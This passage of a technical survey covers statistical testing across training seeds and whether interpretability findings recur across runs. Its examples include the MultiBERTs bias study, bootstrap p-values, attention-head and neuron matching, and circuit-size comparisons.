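If $m$ is 1 instead of 0, the variance doubles. But even a researcher who could observe $\gamma$ directly could estimate its average from $C$ questions only to within a standard error of $1/\sqrt{C}$. The two cases are therefore only one standard error apart, and adding questions doesn't help, because the gap between them shrinks as fast as the standard error.

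In Menzel's terms, no method is uniformly consistent. For any one fixed recipe, some methods become accurate once the table is large enough, but no table size makes a method accurate for all recipes. A procedure that guarantees its error rate in every case will therefore sometimes produce intervals that are too wide. Menzel offers one such procedure, along with a less cautious one that uses McCullagh's loophole by first testing for row and column effects and then adjusting their size before resampling.

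Menzel also simulated the borderline case, again with a test that should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. A standard normal approximation rejected it 10.5% of the time with ten rows and columns and 11.1% with 100. The procedure that first tests for effects rejected it 4.0% of the time with ten and 8.2% with 100. The plain pigeonhole bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee here, but it rejected only 1.8% of the time with ten and 0.6% with 100.

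## Controlled comparisons: interventions tested over many seeds

The main worked example in the MultiBERTs study is an attempt to reduce gender bias. Sellam and colleagues used it to show that testing many runs can reveal effects that a study of one checkpoint may miss.

### Measuring bias over 60 occupations

The task was coreference resolution, working out whom or what a pronoun refers to. Sellam and colleagues kept the weights of each of the 25 MultiBERTs models fixed and trained a small two-layer network on top to judge whether two expressions refer to the same thing. They trained this network five times per model, with different seeds.

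They tested the resulting systems on Winogender, 720 sentences made from templates covering 60 occupations. Each template comes with a male, a female and a neutral pronoun. In one template, a nurse tells a patient that "his", "her" or "their" shift is about to end, and the pronoun refers to the nurse in all three versions.

For each occupation $k$, let $b_k$ be how much more readily the system links the occupation to a female pronoun than to a male one, and let $w_k$ be the share of women in that occupation according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bias score is the correlation between the two across the 60 occupations:

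$$r = \frac{\sum_k (b_k-\bar b)(w_k-\bar w)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (b_k-\bar b)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (w_k-\bar w)^2}}.$$

A score of 0 means the system's preferences have no linear relationship with real employment, and 1 means they follow it exactly. The score ignores the size of the preferences, so a system with tiny preferences that followed employment exactly would still score 1.

Accuracy hardly varied between pretraining seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Depending on the seed, a researcher who tested a single model could have concluded that BERT barely reproduces occupational stereotypes or that the problem is severe.

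Testing a remedy on single models is just as risky. Sellam and colleagues imagine a checkpoint that scores 0.35, falls to 0.25 after a remedy, and scores 0.30 when someone retrains it from scratch with the same remedy. The averages for the 25 untreated runs had a standard deviation of 0.11, so the difference between two untreated runs has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A gap of 0.05 between two separately trained models is therefore almost no evidence of the remedy's effect.

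### Extra training on augmented text

The remedy was counterfactual data augmentation, which adds sentences with randomly swapped gendered pronouns to the training text. This weakens the association between "she" and words such as "nurse". Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 finished models for another 50,000 steps on augmented text. They used a paired test because each treated model could be compared with its own untreated version.

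| Measure | Before | After | Average difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.626 | 0.623 | −0.004 | 0.210 |
| Bias correlation | 0.423 | 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |

(The untreated average was 0.45 in their separate analysis of variation between seeds; their figures for the same models differ slightly from one analysis to another.)

The treated models' scores still ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping the untreated range, but the score fell for most seeds. The result supports the claim that this treatment reduces the correlation on average for models made by the MultiBERTs recipe, though not necessarily in every run.

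The difference in accuracy isn't significant, but a large loss of accuracy is unlikely. If the errors are roughly normal, a p-value of 0.210 for a difference of −0.004 implies a 95% interval from about −1.4 to +0.6 percentage points.

The study compared the treated models with the untreated checkpoints, not with models trained for 50,000 more steps on ordinary text, so some of the improvement could in principle come from the extra training itself. This seems unlikely to explain a fall of more than a third, since the extra steps added only 2.5% to the length of training. Ruling it out still requires a suitable control group, because using 25 seeds shows only whether the effect is repeatable.

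### One comparison, three p-values

Sellam and colleagues then tested whether using augmented text from the beginning would be better. They trained 25 new models on it for two million steps and compared them with the 25 given the shorter treatment. The new models did not share checkpoints with the old ones, so this test was unpaired. Accuracy was almost identical (0.622 and 0.623), and the average bias correlation was 0.192 for the new models and 0.256 for the others.

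They calculated the p-value for this difference in three ways.

| What each resample redraws | Question | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Would new runs of both recipes differ in the same direction on these 60 occupations? | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations | Would these 50 models differ in the same direction on other occupations? | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | Would new runs differ in the same direction on other occupations? | −0.064 | 0.132 |

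All three tests are legitimate, but they test different claims. A developer interested only in these 60 occupations could rely on the p-value of 0.005. The evidence is weak for the broader claim that training on augmented text from the start produces less biased models, because that claim extends to other runs and other occupations. Even the combined test treats the Winogender occupations as a random sample, though people selected them.

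Assuming normal errors, the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 from seeds, 0.041 from occupations and 0.057 from both together. Occupations contribute more than twice as much variance as seeds, so doubling the number of occupations would have reduced the uncertainty more than doubling the number of runs.

The combined figure of 0.057 is also larger than the 0.050 obtained by adding the two variances. This may be partly because the multibootstrap counts interactions three times, but correcting that would not make the result significant. Resampling occupations alone already counts the interaction once, so the true uncertainty can't be smaller than in that test. A corrected p-value would probably lie between 0.05 and 0.10.

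Comparing one model per recipe would have been nearly useless. The standard error from seeds implies that the difference between single runs of the two recipes would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the true difference is −0.064, the from-scratch model would appear more biased in about three out of ten such comparisons.

The recipes also differed in the number of hidden words to predict per training sequence, which was 20 for the from-scratch models and up to 80 in the original MultiBERTs runs. The difference of −0.064 therefore combines the effects of earlier augmentation and fewer hidden words. For anyone who already has a trained model, the shorter treatment seems the better choice, since it achieved about 70% of the total reduction with one fortieth of the training steps.

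### Does longer pretraining help?

The comparison of one and two million pretraining steps used only five runs. The gain on MNLI was 0.7 percentage points (p < 0.001), while the results on RTE and MRPC were inconclusive.

With five runs, a test that uses only the direction of each change can't give a p-value below 1/32. A t test on the five gains, which average 0.7 points, could reach 0.001, but only if their standard deviation were about 0.2 points or less.

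Sellam and colleagues had also looked at histograms of the scores, in which longer training already appeared to help on MNLI. A p-value calculated after seeing the data this way tends to overstate the evidence. Their hypothesis was that training for two million steps produces better models on *most* tasks, and one clear result out of three doesn't establish that.

The one-million-step models in this test were saved halfway through runs planned for two million steps. BERT's training code lowers the learning rate gradually to zero by the last planned step, so the rate at the halfway point was still about half its peak. A run planned for one million steps would have finished with a much lower rate and might have scored higher. The test therefore measures the benefit of completing a two-million-step run over stopping it halfway, which may be greater than the benefit of planning a run for two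 million steps instead of one million.

### A baseline with one run

On SQuAD 2.0, the MultiBERTs models beat the original BERT checkpoint by 1.9 to 2.9 points. To see why this can't establish that the newer recipe is better, let $\theta_{\text{new}}$ and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the average scores of the two recipes, and let $a_0$ be the seed effect of the one original run. Apart from sampling error, the observed gap is

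$$\theta_{\text{new}} - (\theta_{\text{old}} + a_0) = (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}) - a_0.$$

A gap of 2.4 points could mean that the new recipe is 2.4 points better and the original run was typical, or that the recipes are equally good and the original run scored 2.4 points below that recipe's average. Distinguishing these explanations would require more runs of the original recipe, because training more MultiBERTs models would only measure the gap more precisely.

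If the original BERT checkpoint were just one more run of the same recipe, it would rank last among the 26 models on any one benchmark about 4% of the time. But Sellam and colleagues compared the models on ten benchmarks, and if the ten rankings were independent, a typical checkpoint would rank first or last on at least one of them about 55% of the time. The original checkpoint's poor rank on SQuAD is therefore weaker evidence than the 4% figure suggests.

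Better evidence comes from the MultiBERTs runs. After one million steps, the length of the original training run, they matched the original checkpoint on SQuAD but did worse on GLUE, a group of language tasks that includes MNLI. After two million, they matched it on GLUE and beat it on SQuAD. Longer training probably explains much of the SQuAD gap, but no single training length reproduced the original's results on both. Because there is only one original run, we can't tell whether the remaining differences come from other changes in the recipe or from luck.

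### Later tests of interventions

Later studies have used similar tests on models other than BERT. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) resampled both test questions and five training seeds. It used the same questions for both conditions but separate seeds for each. In some of its figures, however, the intervals account only for variation from the choice of questions.

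Including the seeds can change a conclusion, but it did not for Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026). In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, they trained networks to summarize data from sensors in people's homes and tested whether training on longer records made the summaries lose information about changes in a person's behavior. It did, both for people living alone and for shared households, and the result held when they resampled five seeds together with the participants or households.

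Mahmood and colleagues also ran a control in which longer records did not increase the time between the observations that the network learned to treat as similar. The shared households appeared to gain 0.0037 units of information. When the researchers averaged over the seeds and resampled only households, the 95% interval was 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. When they resampled seeds as well, it was −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported no effect. Including the seeds more than doubled the width of this interval, whereas across their analyses, leaving them out made intervals about a fifth too narrow.

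Mahmood and colleagues relied on the bootstrap partly because a two-sided Wilcoxon test, a standard test based on ranks, can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs of runs. This is a poor reason to prefer the bootstrap, because it uses only the same five pairs.

An intervention's effect can be stable across seeds on one outcome and vary widely on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested whether language models benefit from training on artificial bracket patterns before they see ordinary text. Across three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights, the average score on a group of tasks rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. A t interval for the average gain runs from about 1.5 to 2.1, so three runs can provide good evidence when they agree this closely. On the grammar test BLiMP, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a study with one seed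 could have reported either harm or benefit.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) reports that training a model on its own most common answers raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with two others. On the same 175 problems, the model from the first seed learned to solve 20 new problems and lost the ability to solve 11. The models from the other two seeds learned 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24. This reversal would not have been visible in a single run. It did not occur with STaR, an alternative method that improved accuracy with all three seeds.

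Three seeds are common even in careful work, and researchers have handled this limitation in different ways. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by writing Python code. They trained it on examples in which variables persisted from one turn to the next, then ran it in a system that erased them. With a limit of 80 tool calls per turn, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.77 when variables persisted. With a limit of 25, it scored 0.07, compared with 0.66 when variables persisted.

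To test whether a tighter limit makes the mismatch more harmful, May and colleagues resampled three seeds and the tasks together, but they gave more weight to the effect having the same sign in all three seeds. This is more cautious, though if the effect were equally likely to go either way, all three runs would still agree with a prediction one time in eight. Their replications on two other base models add evidence they could not have gotten from more seeds of the same model.

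*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training methods for a model that corrects errors in computer programs, with three seeds for each. A t test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008 on four measures. These low values depend on the assumption that scores are normally distributed across seeds. A permutation test, which shuffles the six runs between the methods and does not assume normality, cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/20.

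A shortage of seeds also limits mixed models. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used them to test whether removing certain sentences from the training text affects what models learn about grammar. In one of its two analyses, filtering changed the log-odds of a correct answer by −0.15. The estimated standard deviation between seeds was 0.03 in both analyses. But with only three seeds, the 95% intervals extended up to 0.17 and 0.15, so the variation between runs could have been as large as the effect.

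Repeating only part of a procedure can also hide variation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared three ways of selecting pretraining text in 36 runs, covering two text sources, two scales and three seeds. A new filter gave the best average score in every combination and with every seed. But the selected text stayed the same across seeds, so the three runs of the random-selection baseline all used the same random selection. In a separate check, a key statistic of the text hardly changed between selections, so this is less of a concern here. In general, any random step in a procedure should vary along with the training seed.

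### Uneven practice

Tests that include training seeds have spread, but they are not standard. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) report in *From tests to effect sizes* that the field has no clear consensus on how to use seeds in significance testing. Some researchers base their tests on several training runs, but Steven Bethard has argued that researchers should optimize the seed, as they do the learning rate, rather than use seeds to estimate a distribution of scores. Optimizing the seed makes sense for someone who wants one good model, but it doesn't show what a recipe usually produces. The chosen seed's advantage also has to hold up on new data, and Jordan found that for image classifiers it often did not.

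Many recent studies train models with several seeds but leave the variation between seeds out of their main intervals. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) averages each problem's result over three seeds, resamples only the problems, and states that its intervals omit training-seed uncertainty. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) does the same with medical images by default and resamples the seeds only in selected analyses. The intervals in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which tests a way to align models during pretraining, also exclude variation between training runs. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) had only one run per condition and acknowledged that this ruled out formal inference.

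Resampling seeds can still underestimate the variance if it ignores the crossed design, in which every seed is tested on the same images. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, first draws three seeds and then draws images within each selected seed. If each seed gets its own draw of images, the effects of hard and easy images partly cancel across seeds, which doesn't happen when the seeds share the same images. The estimated variance due to images is then about a third of what it should be.

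Detecting an effect can take many runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, variation between fine-tuning seeds of a 35-billion-weight model exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per condition. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs.

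Showing that two methods are equally good can be just as demanding. In the comparison for which Knopov and Shvai recommended 12 runs per method, the two runs available had about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence. They suggest running a small pilot to estimate the variation between runs. Since a pilot can easily underestimate that variation, they advise planning around the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval.

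## Do the same mechanisms appear in every run?

Mechanistic findings are harder to compare across seeds than accuracy, because they are often about a specific part of one network. For example, head 3 in layer 5 may not do the same job in another run.

A transformer adds together the outputs of all the attention heads in a layer, so swapping two heads, along with their weights, would leave the network's output exactly the same. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, which can be arranged in about 479 million orders, and the random initial weights influence which head performs which function. The same is true of neurons, the individual units in the feedforward layers that alternate with the attention layers.

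The residual stream, a running list of numbers to which every layer adds its output, has even more freedom. Rotating its coordinates, and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it, leaves the output essentially unchanged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examines nine runs of Pythia 70M using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. An autoencoder fitted to one run failed on the others, and in most layers its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activity. After a rotation aligned another run with the one it was fitted to, it captured 85% to 99% of the variance. Reordering the coordinates would not have been enough, because the rotations were hardly closer to a reordering than random rotations would be.

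### Five kinds of correspondence

Any claim that two runs contain the same mechanism needs a definition of "same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways a mechanism in one network can correspond to a mechanism in another. He borrows the approach from neuroscience, where researchers group cells by function, timing or connections even though no two brains have identical wiring.

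The examples below concern two types of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

| Correspondence | What the runs share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job | Every run has heads that attend to the previous token |
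| Developmental | The time of appearance | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth | These heads are about halfway through the network |
| Relational | The connections to other parts | Induction heads come after previous-token heads and use their output |
| Configurational | The geometry | The heads' weights occupy a particular region of the space of possible weights |

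Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The other kinds of correspondence add detail and can strengthen the case, but a mechanism may have only some of them. Configurational claims are the hardest to test, because researchers first have to describe the region in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the heads or the rotation of the coordinates.

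### Previous-token heads in 36 runs

Trott tested developmental and positional correspondence using nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes: 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. He gave the models ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and measured how much attention every head paid to the previous token. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives from token $i$ to token $j$, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

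$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1).$$

A score of 1 would mean every token attends only to the one before it. He recorded the highest score of any head at each of 16 checkpoints per run. This avoids the matching problem, because the highest score is the same however the heads are numbered.

The highest score rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth function of training step, fitted to all 36 runs, explained 95% of the variance. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

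These figures are high partly because any curves that start low and end high will be strongly correlated, so the R² mostly measures the rise that all the runs share. The timing is also only as precise as the checkpoints. PolyPythias has none between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at step 550 and at step 950 would appear to form at the same time. That gap is still short in a run of 143,000 steps. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the runs' predictions diverged sharply during this period, even as the runs acquired the same type of head.

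Trott found that the heads' positions varied much more across seeds than their timing did. At 14M, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the heads showed some tendency to form in the middle layers. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so the study doesn't show that they contribute to predictions in the same way in every run.

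Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a more specialized task, working out which sense of a word is meant. For example, the clue words "marinated" and "friendly" indicate different senses of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the original Pythia 14M run, two heads in layer 3 began attending to the clue word at about the time the model began to separate the senses. By the end of training, one of them gave the clue word 76% of its attention. Ablating such heads made the model worse at telling senses apart. The developmental analysis gave similar results when they repeated it across the 14M seeds.

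The clue in these sentences always comes right before the noun, so a previous-token head would pass the same test. Rivière and Trott checked this by inserting words such as "kind of" between the clue and the noun, and by using verbs as clues. The 14M heads performed poorly after such changes, while several heads at 410M were more robust. The mechanism that recurs across seeds at 14M may therefore be simpler than one for word senses. Repeating the analysis with more seeds can't settle this, because it only tests whether the pattern is reliable.

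Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared whole networks instead of single heads. They trained a tiny transformer, with 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads, from four different seeds. For each of many tokens in context, they measured how small changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of that token, which gave 16 numbers per token. They then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar numbers close together. Word endings, numerals and repeated phrases appeared in similar places in all four runs, and the map developed in a similar way during training. Renumbering the heads would not change the distances between tokens, so this comparison doesn't require matching heads between runs either. It is close to a test of configurational correspondence, but it relies largely on visual judgment and covers only four very small networks.

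### Matching heads one by one

A stricter approach is to take each attention head in one run and look for its counterpart in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, using roughly 1,200 runs of 26 types of GPT-style model. They trained each type with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each 12-layer type five times.

For each head, they compared its attention pattern on a set of prompts with the patterns of every head in the same layer of another run. They kept the best match and averaged its similarity over all the other runs. With $\bar s(h, h')$ as the average cosine similarity between the patterns of heads $h$ and $h'$, the stability of head $h$ in run $m$ is

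$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\ \max_{h' \in \text{run } n} \bar s(h, h'),$$

where $N$ is the number of runs.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads each, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5 and then rose. The dip in the middle was larger in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, stability increased only slightly, and most heads still matched best with a head at a similar depth. In the middle of the network, though, the best match was often in a neighboring layer. This fits Trott's finding that previous-token heads can form in either of two adjacent layers.

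A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads are the same, because even heads with different functions can have fairly similar attention patterns. Attention weights are never negative, and many heads put most of their attention on the first token. Stability also fell as Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. The middle-layer heads were the least similar to other heads in their own run. A head with several near-copies in its layer is easier to match in another run, so some of the drop in stability in the middle layers may reflect a lack of duplicates.

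Bali and colleagues found that in the deeper layers, unstable heads had more influence on the network than stable heads in the same layer. Heads also became substantially more stable when they changed the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. How similar runs are internally therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

### Matching single neurons

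Individual neurons are much harder to match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five of Mistral's GPT-2 runs at each of two sizes. For every neuron in one run, the paper identified the neuron in each other run with the most strongly correlated activity over 100 million tokens.

With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation will often be fairly high by chance. They therefore subtracted the best correlation they could find after randomly mixing the other network's neurons, which keeps the information in a layer but destroys the individual units. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

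$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of other runs, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixed one. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.2%. Universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular word, some to medical text, and some to a particular letter, with such neurons found for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet. A neuron with a good match in one run tended to have good matches in the others.

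Runs may have more in common than the 5% or less of neurons that match. A function performed by a single neuron in one run may be spread over several in another, and a one-to-one search would then find no match. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the mix of neuron types at each depth was much more consistent across runs than the individual neurons were. In all five GPT-2 Medium runs, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of words became more common in the second half of the network. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set largely replaced them.

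In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied when universal neurons form. They compared the five GPT-2 Small runs at three points in their 400,000 training steps and varied the threshold. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed.

| Training step | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
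| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

At each threshold, the share of neurons that were universal at step 100,000 was already more than four-fifths of the share at step 300,000. Most of the growth in universal neurons must therefore have come before step 100,000, the first checkpoint studied, which is a quarter of the way through training. Mistral's earlier checkpoints could show when that growth happened. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers the figure was over 90%.

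The choice of threshold matters more than the stage of training. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the share of neurons that pass by almost a factor of five, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle requires setting it at 0.5. The often-quoted range of 1% to 5% is the share of neurons that pass one reasonable test.

Nandan and colleagues also report that disabling the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while disabling all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of feedforward neurons hardly matter, which is surprising enough to need independent confirmation.

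### How many heads does a task need?

Researchers can also compare circuits by size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses indirect-object identification, a common test case in circuit research. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with the name that appears only once, "Mary".

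They made pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated, so that the correct answers differed too. While the network processed one prompt, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with the outputs of the same heads on the other prompt. The swap succeeded if the network then preferred the other prompt's answer, which shows that those heads carry the information that decides the answer. If $\mu_S$ is the success rate for a set of heads $S$, the circuit size at threshold $\tau$ is the number of heads in the smallest set that exceeds it:

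$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}.$$

He and colleagues measured this in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and in Mistral's five models of the same size. For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them, so if two heads are enough in some models but not in others, that can't be due to an incomplete search. The counts below for the 0.98 threshold follow from their success rates.

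| Model | Task accuracy | Success, best two heads | Success, best three heads | Heads needed at 0.90 | At 0.95 | At 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 Small | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral, seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral, seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
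| Mistral, seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.90, two heads are enough in all five Mistral models. At 0.95, seeds 49 and 343 need three, while the others still need two. At 0.98, all five need three. Of these three thresholds, only 0.95 separates the seeds, because it falls within the range of their success rates for the best pair, from 0.905 to 0.975. Reporting only the number of heads needed makes these modest differences in success rate sound like differences in kind.

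The agreement at 0.90 is fragile too. With 2,048 pairs of prompts, a success rate of 0.905 has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and seed 343 exceeds the threshold by only 0.5 points. A new set of prompts could easily change its circuit size. He et al. estimate that researchers who judge such claims directly from the results on 100 prompts would accept a claim that is false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they would accept it 16% of the time. Circuit size can also change within a run. In one Mistral model, it went from two to three and back to two at the 0.95 threshold during the second half of training, while accuracy barely changed.

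OpenAI's model differs from the five Mistral models far more than they differ from one another. Its best pair of heads succeeds on 47% of prompt pairs, compared with at least 90% in every Mistral run, so its circuit size would differ from theirs at any threshold between 0.47 and 0.90. The training recipes also differ. Mistral used a public substitute for OpenAI's unreleased training text and scaled the attention calculation differently in each layer. The recipe is a more likely explanation for the gap than the seed, although with only one OpenAI run, we can't tell how much results vary between runs of OpenAI's recipe.

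The table of circuit sizes also doesn't show that the heads are in similar layers across runs. In each Mistral model, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passes the 0.90 threshold. That pair always has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting from 0. The head numbers within those layers follow no pattern, as expected. For this task, approximate depth is a better guide to finding the heads in another run than Trott's results for previous-token heads might suggest.

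He and colleagues found more variation in 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. All 30 learned to tell without error whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. At a threshold of 0.90, ten networks needed two of their six internal units to carry the answer, 19 needed three and one needed four.

### The same algorithm with different parts

Two networks could use different attention heads and still implement the same algorithm. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked the circuit for indirect-object identification through training in Pythia models of several sizes. Individual heads sometimes took on or lost a role, even late in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to use more components.

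That study did not compare seeds. Checkpoints from one run share a history, so their agreement doesn't show that another run would learn the same algorithm. The agreement between sizes is more informative because each size was trained separately from its own initial weights. It suggests that the algorithm doesn't depend on one particular set of initial weights, though only repeated runs of the same size could show how often it appears.

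Networks trained on modular addition do not always learn the same algorithm. In this task, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 when counting to 12. Early work found networks that represent each number as an angle and add the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this the Clock algorithm and describes other networks that use the Pizza algorithm, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Some networks contain several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm.

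Which algorithm appears depends on the network's width and attention strength, and the transitions between algorithms are sharp. Both properties are part of the recipe, so this is mainly evidence that changing the recipe can change the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges that such results had made universal mechanisms look untenable, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that the different circuits share. Whether two networks "do the same thing" can therefore depend on how abstractly researchers describe their algorithms.

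### New analyses of the same network

Many studies of stability vary only the examples, the analysis seed or the analysis tool, and never retrain the network. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison of "random initializations", but it repeated its circuit search on the same models, using three seeds and different subsets of examples. The resulting circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0.

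*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee of this kind. It repeatedly deletes a random part of the example set, searches for a circuit in what remains, and counts how often each component appears. A component enters the final circuit if the probability of finding it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and stays out if the probability of not finding it does. Otherwise the method makes no decision. If each example has probability $p$ of deletion, the decisions provably stay the same after up to

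$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples, with a chosen level of confidence. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this gives five changes. The guarantee makes a circuit less dependent on the researcher's choice of examples, though it doesn't extend to retrained networks.

Sparse autoencoder features are easy to misread when comparing runs, because the autoencoders have training seeds of their own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Meta's open language model Llama 3 8B, varying just the autoencoders' seed. Only 30% of about 131,000 features appeared in both autoencoders. If someone retrained a language model, fitted an autoencoder to each version and found that 30% of the features matched, the mismatch could come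 entirely from the autoencoders.

The features that fail to recur seem to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same limited region of the model's activity, which different autoencoders divided in different ways.

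Two features that point in nearly the same direction need a further check, because removing each one can affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass each test. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs with matching effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

Circuit searches can also give different results on the same model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five fixed Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, but they varied how common the tokens were and ran each search three times. The searches selected different connections even when the tokens were equally common. Yet connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones,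 and vice versa. In the models above 70M, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

A study of seeds needs to test whether circuits vary more between runs than between searches of the same run. If two searches of the same network overlap by 0.6, and searches of two different runs also overlap by 0.6 after matching their heads, there is no evidence that the seed changed the circuit. Testing what the circuits do also helps. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that used separate components for two different rules, and showed that their tests could detect this difference.

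### Which descriptions survive a new seed

The studies that retrained language models tested descriptions at very different levels of detail.

| Description of a mechanism | Result with a new training seed |
|---|---|
| Some head attends to the previous token | Recurred at all four Pythia sizes |
| Such heads form around step 1,000 | Recurred, as far as the checkpoints can show |
| The mix of neuron types changes with depth in a certain way | Recurred in five GPT-2 Medium runs |
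| A head with this job is at about this depth | Often recurred, with shifts of a layer or so |
| A certain number of heads is enough for the task | Depended on the threshold |
| This neuron responds to these inputs | Recurred for about 1% to 5% of neurons |
| Head 3 in layer 5 does this job | No reason to expect it to recur |

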